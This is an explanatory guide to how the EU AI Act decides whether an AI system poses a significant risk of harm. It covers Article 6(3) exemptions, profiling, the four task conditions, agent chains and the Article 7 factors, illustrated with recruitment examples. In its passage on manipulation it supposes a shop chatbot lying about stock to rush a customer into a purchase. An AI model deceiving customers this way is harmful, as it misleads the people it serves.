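# How to judge whether an AI system's outputs pose a significant risk of harm under EU law

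## What EU law asks an assessor to decide

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it. The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts a long list of duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, and leaves most of the rest alone. Many systems face either heavy duties or almost none, depending on whether they are judged to pose a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The company that sells the system makes that judgement first, before the system reaches the market.

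### Systems, outputs and the people responsible for them

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Software that does not infer in this sense falls outside the Act, even if it automates a decision.

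Most of the difficulty comes from the word "influence". A ranking of job applicants harms nobody until someone acts on it, as when a recruiter invites only the top ten and a good candidate in eleventh place hears nothing. So an assessor usually has to consider what a person or another machine does with the output. Some content causes harm directly. A fake intimate image, for example, injures the person it depicts even if nobody bases a decision on it.

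The company that develops the recruitment software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The employer that uses it is the deployer, a term that covers anyone using an AI system under their own authority except in a personal, non-professional activity. The national market surveillance authority supervises both and can order a system off the market. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has taken over that role, with some exceptions, for systems that run on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or corporate group and for those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The job applicants, who would bear any harm, have no part in the classification.

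### Why the intended purpose decides

A provider classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. How customers actually use the system does not settle its classification, even though harm comes from actual use. This is because the provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, when there is no actual use to examine. The provider also has more control over its own documents than over what its customers do.

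A provider might state a harmless purpose to avoid a high-risk classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation on 19 May 2026, address part of this problem. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Any exclusion has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's material, so ruling out recruitment in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising shows the product sorting CVs.

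Actual use can still matter under Article 25. If an employer takes a general writing assistant that nobody had classed as high-risk and turns it into a tool for ranking applicants, the employer has changed its intended purpose and may take on the duties of a provider. The Act uses a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that fall outside the intended purpose but follow from predictable human behaviour. Such misuse does count elsewhere, for instance in the new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent.

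### Levels of regulation and the two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. At the top are nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of these bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI-generated non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026. High-risk systems come next, followed by limited-risk systems, which carry transparency duties such as marking synthetic content. The fourth level covers all other systems, for which the Act has no mandatory requirements. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count only three levels, because legal scholars dispute that "limited risk" is a level of its own. The question here is whether a system is high-risk, and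 *Article 6*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, sets out two ways a system can qualify.

The first way an AI system can be high-risk is under product-safety law. This applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws also require an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that guides a surgical robot is one example. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An assessor must therefore still judge harm, but only to physical health and safety, not to rights. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, which lists products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Sectoral law is to contain equivalent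 requirements for them instead.

The second way is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) gives under slightly longer names:

- biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure, such as transport
- education and training
- work, including hiring, managing staff and becoming self-employed
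- essential services, both private and public, and state benefits
- policing and other law enforcement
- migration, asylum and borders
- the courts and democratic processes

Besides working in one of these areas, the system must match one of the specific uses the annex describes there, such as scoring exams or assessing whether someone should get a loan.

An AI system is high-risk by default if its use is listed in Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts such a system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and if it meets one of four conditions about the kind of task it performs. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. It also does not apply to systems that are high-risk through the product route, because it is an exception only to the Annex III rule.

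### Risk, harm and the Charter

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm will occur and the severity of that harm. The definition comes from engineering and product safety, where it is fairly easy to apply. For example, an engineer can count how often a brake fails in a million journeys and how many injuries result.

The Act applies the same definition to health, safety and fundamental rights, which are rather different kinds of interest. Gasiola and colleagues show from the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, that health covers physical, psychological and public health. Safety ranges from product safety and safety at work to the protection of property. Fundamental rights are those in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which since 2009 has bound the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU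 law. The Charter protects human dignity (Article 1), personal data (Article 8), freedom of expression (Article 11), non-discrimination (Article 21) and a fair trial (Article 47), among many other rights. A court can decide whether somebody has violated one of these rights, but it does not normally measure the extent of the violation, and there is no obvious equivalent for dignity of a measure such as injuries per million journeys.

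There is some doubt about how far the list extends. Article 1, in the legal database AGORA's copy, names democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among the things the Act protects. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that an assessor must consider these too. Article 6(3), however, refers only to the health, safety or fundamental rights "of natural persons". Under that wording, a provider deciding whether an exemption applies could count damage to an election, for example, only after tracing it to the rights of particular people, such as voters.

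The Act does not define "significant risk". A European Parliament negotiating text, preserved by Digital Policy Alert, defined it as a risk that is significant because of the combination of its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and its ability to affect one person, many people or a particular group. The final Article 3 kept the definition of "risk" but dropped this one. The dropped definition would not have set a threshold either, but it would have given every assessor the same five factors to consider.

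### Where the Act requires a judgement of harm

Article 6(3) is the central provision on this subject, but it is one of several points at which different people have to judge harm, at different times.

| Provision | Who judges, and when | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, prohibitions | Provider or deployer, before marketing or using the system | Is this a banned practice? For some practices, is significant harm likely? | A ban, if the answer is yes |
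| Article 6(3), exemption | Provider, before the system goes on the market or into service | Is this Annex III system free of significant risk? | If so, no high-risk duties, but the provider must document its assessment and register the system |
| Article 7, changing the list | European Commission, when it amends Annex III | Is the risk of a new use at least as great as that of the uses already listed? | The Commission may add the use |
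| Article 9, risk management | Provider of a high-risk system, continuously | Is the residual risk, after protective measures, acceptable? | Further measures, if it is not |
| Article 27, fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | Certain deployers, before first use | How might this use harm the people it affects? | The deployer reports the results to the market surveillance authority |
| Article 79, supervision | Market surveillance authority, when it has sufficient reason | Does the system present a risk, and does it comply with the Act? | Corrective action, withdrawal or recall, if it does not comply |
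| Article 80, supervision | Market surveillance authority, when it doubts an exemption | Is the exempted system in fact high-risk? | An order to comply, and in some cases a fine |

The thresholds differ, even though they share one definition of risk, so an answer under one article does not carry over to another. The Article 5 ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities applies where a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 6(3) concerns a significant *risk* of harm, which a small probability of something terrible might satisfy. Article 7 sets a comparison instead of a fixed level. Under the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, a new use must carry a risk "equivalent to, or greater than" that of uses already on the list. Under Article 9, the provider has already accepted that the system is high-risk,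 and the assessor decides how much risk may remain.

Under Article 82 of the AI Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 82 Compliant AI Systems Which Present a Risk*), an authority can find that a high-risk system meets every requirement of the Act and still presents a risk, and can order the operator to deal with it.

The supervisory rows act as a check on the earlier ones. *Article 79*, in the European Commission's edition, requires an authority with sufficient reason for concern to evaluate the system and, if it finds a breach, to set a deadline of at most 15 working days for correcting it. Under *Article 80*, in the same edition, a provider that wrongly but honestly claimed the exemption gets an order to comply and faces a fine only if it fails to do so in time, but a provider that misclassified its system to escape the requirements faces a fine for the misclassification itself.

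A separate test of "systemic risk" applies to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it depends on a model's level of capability or on designation by the Commission.

### What applies when

The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Its main effect on this subject is to delay the rules on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 to systems that are high-risk through Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 to those that are high-risk through Annex I. The postponed rules include Articles 6(3), 7, 9 and 27. The supervisory procedures in Articles 79 and 80 apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, so authorities had the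 procedure for overturning an exemption well before any provider had to claim one.

If a provider has lawfully put even a single unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. An assessor in 2028 will therefore sometimes have to establish when a product was first put on the market before assessing its risk of harm.

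One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. These are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one has appeared, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The others are still in development. Even a full set would help more with meeting the requirements for high-risk systems than with deciding whether a system is high-risk.

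### A judgement without a method

Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the Act gives no scale for severity, no unit for probability and no rule for combining the two. Gasiola and colleagues looked for a method in the official material, from the Commission's impact assessment of 2021 to its guidelines of 2025, and found none. The draft guidelines of May 2026 mainly give providers worked examples of systems that are or are not high-risk. These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

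Gasiola and colleagues think that fundamental rights can be reconciled with measurement, though other scholars they cite consider it a contradiction to put a number on a right. A provider must still reach a conclusion about the risk and write it down, and it saves money if it concludes that the risk is "not significant". Gasiola and colleagues warn that letting providers and deployers choose the method invites "risk hacking", in which a company picks the measurements that keep its system out of the high-risk class.

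Suppose that recruitment software wrongly screens out one in a thousand qualified applicants, and that ten thousand qualified people apply through it in a year. Each applicant has a 0.1 per cent probability of being harmed. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one applicant is harmed during the year is above 99.9 per cent. Both figures fit the definition of risk in Article 3(2), and no provision of the Act settles which one the provider should use.

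## When a listed system is exempt because it poses no significant risk

A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must be able to demonstrate its grounds later. It has to determine whether Annex III covers the use, whether the system profiles people, whether its task meets one of four conditions, and whether it is part of a larger system that shapes decisions about individuals. The European Commission addresses these questions in its draft guidelines of May 2026, and many of its answers depend on small differences in what a system does.

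### Whether Annex III covers the use

A system outside Annex III needs no exemption, so its provider doesn't have to document an assessment or register anything. The Commission treats the list of uses as exhaustive but interprets each entry by its function. The employment entry, for example, covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, and the Commission counts as recruitment everything from the first search for possible candidates to the conclusion of a contract.

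It can be hard to tell whether a tool is on the list. In the Commission's view, a tool that only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements is not, because its purpose is not to recruit or select anyone. A tool that writes job descriptions may be listed. It qualifies for the exemption if it only writes up tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already chosen. If it chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because they help determine who gets the job. If it derives them from past hiring, it may also repeat past discrimination.

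Who controls the tool also matters. Software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker and shows the result to nobody else is outside the entry. An employment agency's system that ranks candidates for vacancies is high-risk, even though the calculation may be almost identical, because the agency's caseworkers use the output to decide which employers hear about the jobseeker.

### Why profiling rules out an exemption

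An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small or unlikely the harm. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Commission divides the definition into three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance, health, reliability or movements. An AI system always involves automated processing, so in practice a provider only has to check the other two.

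The Commission says that evaluation always includes prediction, assessment or judgement. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, but it becomes profiling if the purpose is to predict how the members of each group will behave. A customs system that uses the container number, route and payment method to estimate whether a consignment breaks the rules does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods rather than people.

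A provider cannot claim the exemption if its system profiles people, even if they are not the people the decision concerns. In one of the Commission's examples, a system checks recruitment decisions for departures from company policy, and might qualify for the exemption if it did only that. But it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. It therefore profiles the recruiters and does not qualify.

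This rule settles many cases in hiring, lending and policing, where scoring systems often exist to judge individuals. A provider cannot avoid the rule by arguing that its profiling is accurate or that little depends on it. But the rule also simplifies the assessment, because an assessor who finds profiling in a listed system can classify the system as high-risk without judging the risk of harm.

### What the four conditions cover

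A listed system that does not profile people can qualify for the exemption if its intended task meets any one of four conditions. The Commission reads all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

Condition (a) covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task. *Recital 53* in the Act's preamble, which explains the exemption, gives as examples turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates among a large number of applications. The Commission adds a system that sorts applications to schools or universities by the level of education applied for. The condition does not cover systems that make value judgements. A system that files visa documents into folders such as "travel itinerary" and "identity documents" could qualify, but not if it scores or ranks the documents or labels some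 of them "less useful" for the official who will examine the case.

Condition (b) covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity. The system may refine that result but not replace it. Recital 53 mentions software that adjusts the tone or style of a document that a person has already drafted. A system that checks a human decision and proposes a substantially different one is outside the condition. The Commission notes that the legislators chose the word "improve" rather than "review", and concludes that an improvement must not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected.

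That conclusion is hard to reconcile with another of the Commission's examples, in which it accepts under condition (b) a quality assurance system that flags errors or contradictions in finished work. If such a system points out an arithmetical mistake in a benefits decision and the official corrects it, the claimant receives a different amount of money. Perhaps the Commission would answer that the official made the change and the system only drew attention to the mistake, but it does not say so in the draft.

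Condition (c) concerns systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns. A school might use one to check whether a teacher has marked some pupils more harshly than the teacher's usual pattern would suggest. The Commission notes that this condition gives a system a larger role than the others do, because the comparison may lead somebody to revise the original decision. In return it sets three limits:

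- The human assessment must be complete before the system runs.
- The system may only compare decisions after the fact. It may not work out criteria from old decisions and propose a new assessment based on them.
- A person must properly review any discrepancy before the original assessment changes, looking again at the material behind that assessment as well as at the system's result. The system therefore has to explain the discrepancy and not merely raise a flag.

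A tool that analyses a benefits office's completed eligibility checks for quality assurance could meet these limits, but one that learned from those checks how officials usually decide and then suggested outcomes for new claims would not.

Condition (d) covers preparatory tasks, meaning work done before the assessment begins, whereas a narrow procedural task may also take place during it. Recital 53 lists indexing, searching, linking data and translating initial documents. The Commission distinguishes between providing general information and giving a view on the particular case. A system is preparatory if it gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, but not if it recommends how to decide the claim.

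Some of the examples under these conditions are very similar. The Commission would exempt a system that organises the CVs received for a vacancy into a database that recruiters can search, but not one that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience and technical skills, searches CV databases and professional sites, and produces a shortlist. Yet a recruiter who searches the first database for "Java, five years" also gets a short list of people. The difference is presumably whether the system only retrieves records that contain the search terms or also judges how well each person fits, but many modern search tools do some of both. The draft is also unclear about which condition exempts the database, because it describes the work as a narrow procedural task but cites point (d), the condition for preparatory tasks.

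### What counts as material influence

The four conditions are based on the idea of material influence. According to recital 53, a system lacks material influence if it has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision, whether human or automated.

The definition of material influence seems to concern what the output is supposed to contribute when the system works properly. Recital 53 gives translation as an example of an exempt task, and the Commission gives interview scheduling as another, although both can affect an outcome, as almost any software can. A translation program can garble an asylum seeker's statement, and a scheduling program can book an interview when the candidate cannot come. A ranking of candidates, by contrast, is meant to contribute an opinion on their merits, which is part of the substance of a hiring decision. On this reading, the ranking has material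 influence even if, in a given case, the recruiter would have picked the same people without it.

This overlooks some serious errors. The Commission would exempt a system that checks applicants' professional accreditations against official registers and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", with human staff following up any problem. The answer is purely factual, and the system does not evaluate anyone. But if the system fails to match names with unusual spellings, and the staff are too busy to investigate, a qualified lawyer may miss out on a job. The Commission does not consider the error rate when explaining why the system is exempt.

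The Commission is also vague about how much influence is too much. In different places it refers to outputs that "appreciably" influence a decision, "meaningfully" affect it or play a "decisive role". These are not equivalent, because a score that counts for a tenth of the final mark may be appreciable without being decisive. For condition (d), at least, the draft gives a more usable test. A system that makes a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not meet the condition, apparently whatever weight the human gives its output. Experiments can measure how much outputs sway people, but the Commission does not include one in its list of what a provider's assessment should contain.

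### Why a human reviewer is not enough

The Commission rejects the argument that a system has no material influence, and is therefore exempt, because a person is responsible for every final decision. Requiring human involvement does not change the system's purpose, which is what brings it within Annex III. Human involvement can matter only as evidence about the system's task. For example, it may help to show that a person had already completed the work that the system improves.

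The structure of the Act also suggests that adding a human reviewer should not be enough to exempt a system. Article 14 already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If that oversight took a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could meet this one requirement and avoid the others, including those on data quality and accuracy.

The Commission's recruitment examples apply this strictly. One system compares CVs with a job description and produces a list such as the "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can review, override or supplement the list, but it remains their primary input, so the system is high-risk. Another runs background checks and labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but an employer with many applicants may use the labels to exclude people before any staff member has looked at their files, so the reviewer never sees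 the candidates whom the system has harmed.

### Chains of systems and AI agents

A provider could also try to avoid high-risk status by splitting a product into small modules. One might extract the text of a CV, a second list the candidate's skills, a third compare them with the vacancy, and a fourth write the interview invitations. Several of these would look procedural on their own. The Commission would treat the modules as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Modules that would be exempt by themselves then lose the exemption.

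A procedural or preparatory function connected to a high-risk system can stay exempt only if it is separable from that system and does not structure or feed the outputs that influence the case. A program that converts scanned CVs into text makes no judgement, but if a ranking system depends on that text, the program arguably feeds the ranking. The same program would have a stronger claim to exemption if it were sold separately for storing and searching documents.

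The rule also applies to AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that plan a series of steps, use external tools such as databases and email, and carry out many of the steps without human approval. The Act does not define "agent" or treat agents as a separate class. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the domain it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. One of their examples is a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails, which they class as high-risk. According to the Commission, a system that only schedules interviews is exempt, but this agent schedules interviews for candidates it has selected itself.

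When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover agents in two paragraphs that are not quite consistent. Under paragraph 75, linked actions count together as long as they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 denies the exemption, without that condition, to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, paragraph 90 would remove the exemption from a recruitment office's duplicate detector only because an agent had used it. Paragraph 75 is the more plausible rule, because the draft elsewhere keeps the exemption available for functions that are genuinely separable.

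The draft is less helpful when nobody sells the chain as a product. An employer might buy an exempt CV database from one company, connect it to a general-purpose agent from another and instruct the agent to choose whom to interview. If neither company intended that use, each may have classified its own product correctly. The employer introduced the high-risk purpose and may take on a provider's duties under Article 25.

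### Two recruitment tools compared

Suppose a company sells two tools to employers. One files each application under the vacancy the applicant named and removes duplicates. The other compares applicants with the job description and ranks them.

The filing tool probably falls within Annex III, because it handles job applications and the Commission reads "analyse and filter job applications" broadly. It uses personal data, such as names and email addresses, but it does not profile anybody because it does not evaluate them. It fits condition (a) closely, since recital 53 mentions both sorting documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The company can claim the exemption if the tool does not feed a larger system that influences hiring.

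Two design choices could put that claim in doubt. If the tool filed people under the vacancy it rated most suitable, it would be assessing their fit for a job, which is an evaluation and very likely profiling. Removing duplicates also carries a risk. In its visa example, the Commission accepts a system that detects and marks exact duplicates, provided it does not filter out or hide documents. A recruitment tool that deletes near-duplicates might discard a candidate's corrected CV, or the application of a different person with the same name. The company would have a stronger case if the tool marked only exact duplicates and left any deletion to the recruiter.

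The ranking tool profiles candidates because it processes personal data to judge how suitable each one is. That makes it high-risk, so the company does not need to examine the four conditions. The tool would meet none of them anyway. A ranking is a value judgement, which rules out condition (a), and there is no completed human assessment for it to improve or check, which rules out (b) and (c). It also evaluates each candidate specifically, so it is not preparatory under (d). All of this holds even though the employer is free to ignore the ranking.

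If the company combines the tools so that the filing tool supplies applications to the ranking tool, the whole package is high-risk. It may still sell the filing tool separately as an exempt system. It should describe that product carefully, because the Commission's general overview of the Act lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk system. The Commission presumably means sorting by merit, but customers could not tell from an advertisement for "CV sorting" which kind of sorting the product does.

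### How the exemption arose, and where the guidelines stand

Under the Commission's original proposal of 2021, every system on the Annex III list was high-risk. In its negotiating position of December 2022, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed exempting a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to the relevant action or decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed instead that a listed system should be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm, and it included the five-factor definition of that term which the final Act omits. Parliament's own lawyers criticised the exemption during the negotiations that followed.

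The final text keeps Parliament's "significant risk of harm" as the general standard and replaces the Council's "purely accessory" with the absence of material influence. It also adds the four conditions and the rule on profiling. This history explains why the article contains both a broad risk standard and a list of tasks, but it does not settle how they fit together.

The Commission's guidelines were supposed to help with that. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but the draft appeared only on 19 May. The consultation stayed open until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. In the general principles part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission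 also commits to consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, through which the member states give their input, before adopting the text.

Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by a compliance-software vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version of its guidelines on high-risk classification by the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warned its clients that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

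### Must a provider assess the risk separately?

Paragraph 88 of the draft contains the most disputed sentence on the exemption. The Commission says there that a system that meets one of the four conditions may count as posing no significant risk even though some risks remain. It adds that, beyond the conditions, there is "no separate or independent assessment" of whether the system poses a significant risk, or any risk.

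Gasiola and colleagues, whose paper does not discuss the draft guidelines, read Article 6(3) differently. They think it requires a concrete risk assessment. They write that the four conditions "indicate the absence of significant risks", and that a listed system may also cease to be high-risk if the assessment shows it is unlikely to interfere with people's rights. They do not say whether such a system must also meet one of the conditions.

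That leaves three possible rules. Under a conditions-only rule, which is the Commission's, a system is exempt if and only if it meets at least one condition, apart from the rules on profiling and combined systems. Under a conditions-plus-risk rule, the system must meet a condition and the provider must also show that no significant risk remains. Under a risk-alone rule, the conditions are only examples, and a system is exempt if the provider shows that the risk is low. Gasiola and colleagues' passage on low probability points towards the risk-alone rule.

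The choice of rule affects some systems and not others:

| Annex III system | Conditions only | Conditions plus risk | Risk alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that files job applications by vacancy, with little potential for harm | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Interview scheduler that could expose candidates' disabilities | Exempt | High-risk, if the risk is significant | High-risk, if the risk is significant |
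| Safety component that controls a water supply and is very unlikely to fail | High-risk | High-risk | Possibly exempt |
| Tool that ranks job applicants by profiling them | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |

The scheduler is a variation on one of the Commission's examples, in which candidates can request a sign-language interpreter or extra time. The Commission exempts the system because its purpose is purely logistical. But the scheduler holds information that reveals disabilities. A leak, or a prejudiced recruiter who sees the request before the interview, could harm a candidate even though the system hasn't evaluated anyone. Under the conditions-only rule, the provider doesn't have to consider these risks when it classifies the system, though data protection and equality law would still apply.

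The risk-alone rule has the weakest support in the text. Under the second subparagraph of Article 6(3), the exemption "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled", and nothing there presents the conditions as examples. Article 6(6) also weakens the case for the rule. It lets the Commission add conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence of listed systems that do not pose a significant risk, and the Commission would hardly need that power if those systems were already exempt.

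Recital 53 is more favourable to the risk-alone rule. It says that systems without material influence "could include" those meeting the conditions, which suggests an open list. It also gives a second reason why a listed system may pose no significant risk, which is that it may "not harm those interests substantially", whether or not it influences a decision. But a recital explains the law and cannot override an article. Recital 53 also refers to providers claiming the exemption "on the basis of the conditions referred to above", so it gives the risk-alone rule only limited support.

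Choosing between the other two rules is harder. The words "shall apply" could mean that a system is exempt if it meets a condition. They could also mean that a provider whose system meets a condition may rely on the first subparagraph, but must still satisfy its standard, the absence of a significant risk of harm. Under the conditions-only rule, that standard would have little effect.

Recital 53 supports the conditions-only rule by explaining why the risk is low under each condition. Procedural tasks, for example, pose "only limited risks", and using the system in a sensitive area does not increase them. On one reading, the legislators assessed the risk themselves, once, for whole categories of task. The rule is also easier to apply. Without it, the provider of an interview scheduler would have to estimate the probability and severity of every harm, and the Act gives no method for doing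 so.

The principle that exceptions should be read narrowly supports conditions plus risk, because that rule exempts fewer systems. The Commission applies the principle when it interprets the individual conditions, but does not explain why it should apply only to them. The "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about is also less of a danger under this rule than under risk alone. A provider could obtain an exemption under risk alone by choosing a convenient risk estimate, but under conditions plus risk its system would also have to meet a condition, in which case the Commission's rule would have exempted it anyway.

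The draft does not follow paragraph 88 consistently either. In that paragraph, the Commission requires providers to interpret the conditions in light of the rule that a system should not materially influence the outcome. It goes further in paragraph 247, on recruitment, where it says that "it is key to examine" the potential impact on candidates' careers or the risk of discrimination when deciding whether a system meets a condition. This is an assessment of harm, even if it is part of applying the conditions. The two rules therefore differ less in practice than paragraph 88 suggests. They differ mainly for systems like the scheduler, which meet a condition and have no material influence on a decision but could cause serious harm in some other way.

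Until the Court of Justice rules on the point, a cautious provider can prepare for both readings. The Commission expects the written assessment to state the system's intended purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile people. None of this requires estimating the probability or severity of harm. A provider that includes only these items would have no assessment of risk to show a court that applied the conditions-plus-risk rule, so it would be sensible to add a short account of the harms the system could still cause and why they are not significant.

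## Judging how serious a harm is

To explain why its system's remaining harms are not significant, a provider needs a way to tell serious harms from slight ones. The AI Act's one full list of relevant factors is in Article 7, but only the Commission has to apply it. Two of the bans in Article 5 also depend on whether a harm is "significant". Some legal scholars have worked out more detailed criteria, while others doubt that anyone can measure harm to a right.

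### The factors in Article 7

The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add new uses to it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the two conditions. The new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must at least equal that of the systems already on the list. When it compares the risks, the Commission has to take eleven factors into account:

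| Article 7(2) | What the Commission considers | Mainly relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The system's intended purpose | Both severity and probability |
| (b) | How widely people use the system, or are likely to | Probability and the number of people affected |
| (c) | The nature and amount of the data, especially sensitive data such as health records | Severity |
| (d) | How autonomously the system acts, and whether a human can override it | Probability |
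| (e) | Harm the system has already caused, or significant concerns about it, for example in reports to authorities | Probability |
| (f) | The extent of the harm: its intensity, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group | Severity |
| (g) | How far people depend on the outcome, especially if they cannot reasonably opt out | Severity |
| (h) | Imbalance of power, or vulnerability due to status, authority, knowledge, circumstances or age | Severity |
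| (i) | How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | Severity |
| (j) | The size and likelihood of the benefits | Neither |
| (k) | Whether existing EU law offers effective redress, or prevents or greatly reduces the risk | Both severity and probability |

The Act does not sort the factors into severity and probability, so the last column is open to argument. It also does not weight them. Factor (j) is relevant to deciding whether to regulate, but it has little bearing on how serious a harm is. For example, a fraud detector may save a benefits office a great deal of money, but that does not reduce the harm to a family wrongly accused because of it.

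Factor (k) leaves out claims for damages, so the Commission cannot discount a harm on the ground that victims could sue for money. Under factor (i), outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. Article 7 is about those outcomes, so reversibility can hardly ever count in a new use's favour. If a system gives a pupil the wrong exam mark and so interferes with the right to education, the mark does not count as easily reversible even if the school corrects it the next morning.

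A new use must be compared with the uses already listed in Annex III, which include both exam scoring and the assessment of asylum applications. The Act does not specify whether the new use has to match the least harmful of these or a typical one. The Commission could add far more uses if matching the least harmful were enough.

A provider claiming the Article 6(3) exemption does not have to use these factors, but there is a good argument for doing so. Article 7(3) lets the Commission remove a use that no longer poses "any significant risks", judged by the same eleven factors, as long as the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. That phrase is very close to "significant risk of harm" in Article 6(3), which has no list of its own. The main factor missing from the list is duration, which was part of the definition of "significant risk" that the legislators dropped.

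The first version of Annex III appeared in the European Commission's April 2021 proposal, which was accompanied by the *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021). According to recital 52 of the final Act, the legislators identified the listed systems with the same methodology and criteria that now govern changes to the list. Gasiola and colleagues point out that they judged whole categories of use in the abstract, not individual products. Since the Commission never presented a specific method for calculating risk, an outsider cannot retrace how it compared, say, credit scoring with border control. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, objected in *AIA in-depth #3a*, its analysis of the 2021 proposal, that the limited set of criteria favoured some considerations and excluded others, contrary to fundamental rights doctrine.

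### Significant harm from manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or has that as its objective, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

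Manipulation alone is therefore not enough. If a shop's chatbot lies about its stock to hurry a customer into buying a €15 kettle, it has distorted a decision, but the harm is slight. Other law may still apply. Recital 29, in the Council of the EU's text of the Act, notes that consumer law already prohibits unfair commercial practices that cause economic harm, whether or not they involve AI. It also says that common and legitimate practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

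The same recital gives some idea of what "significant" means. It refers in particular to sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and it includes harms that build up over time. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices call for a case-by-case judgement based on the harm's severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, and on the vulnerability of the people affected.

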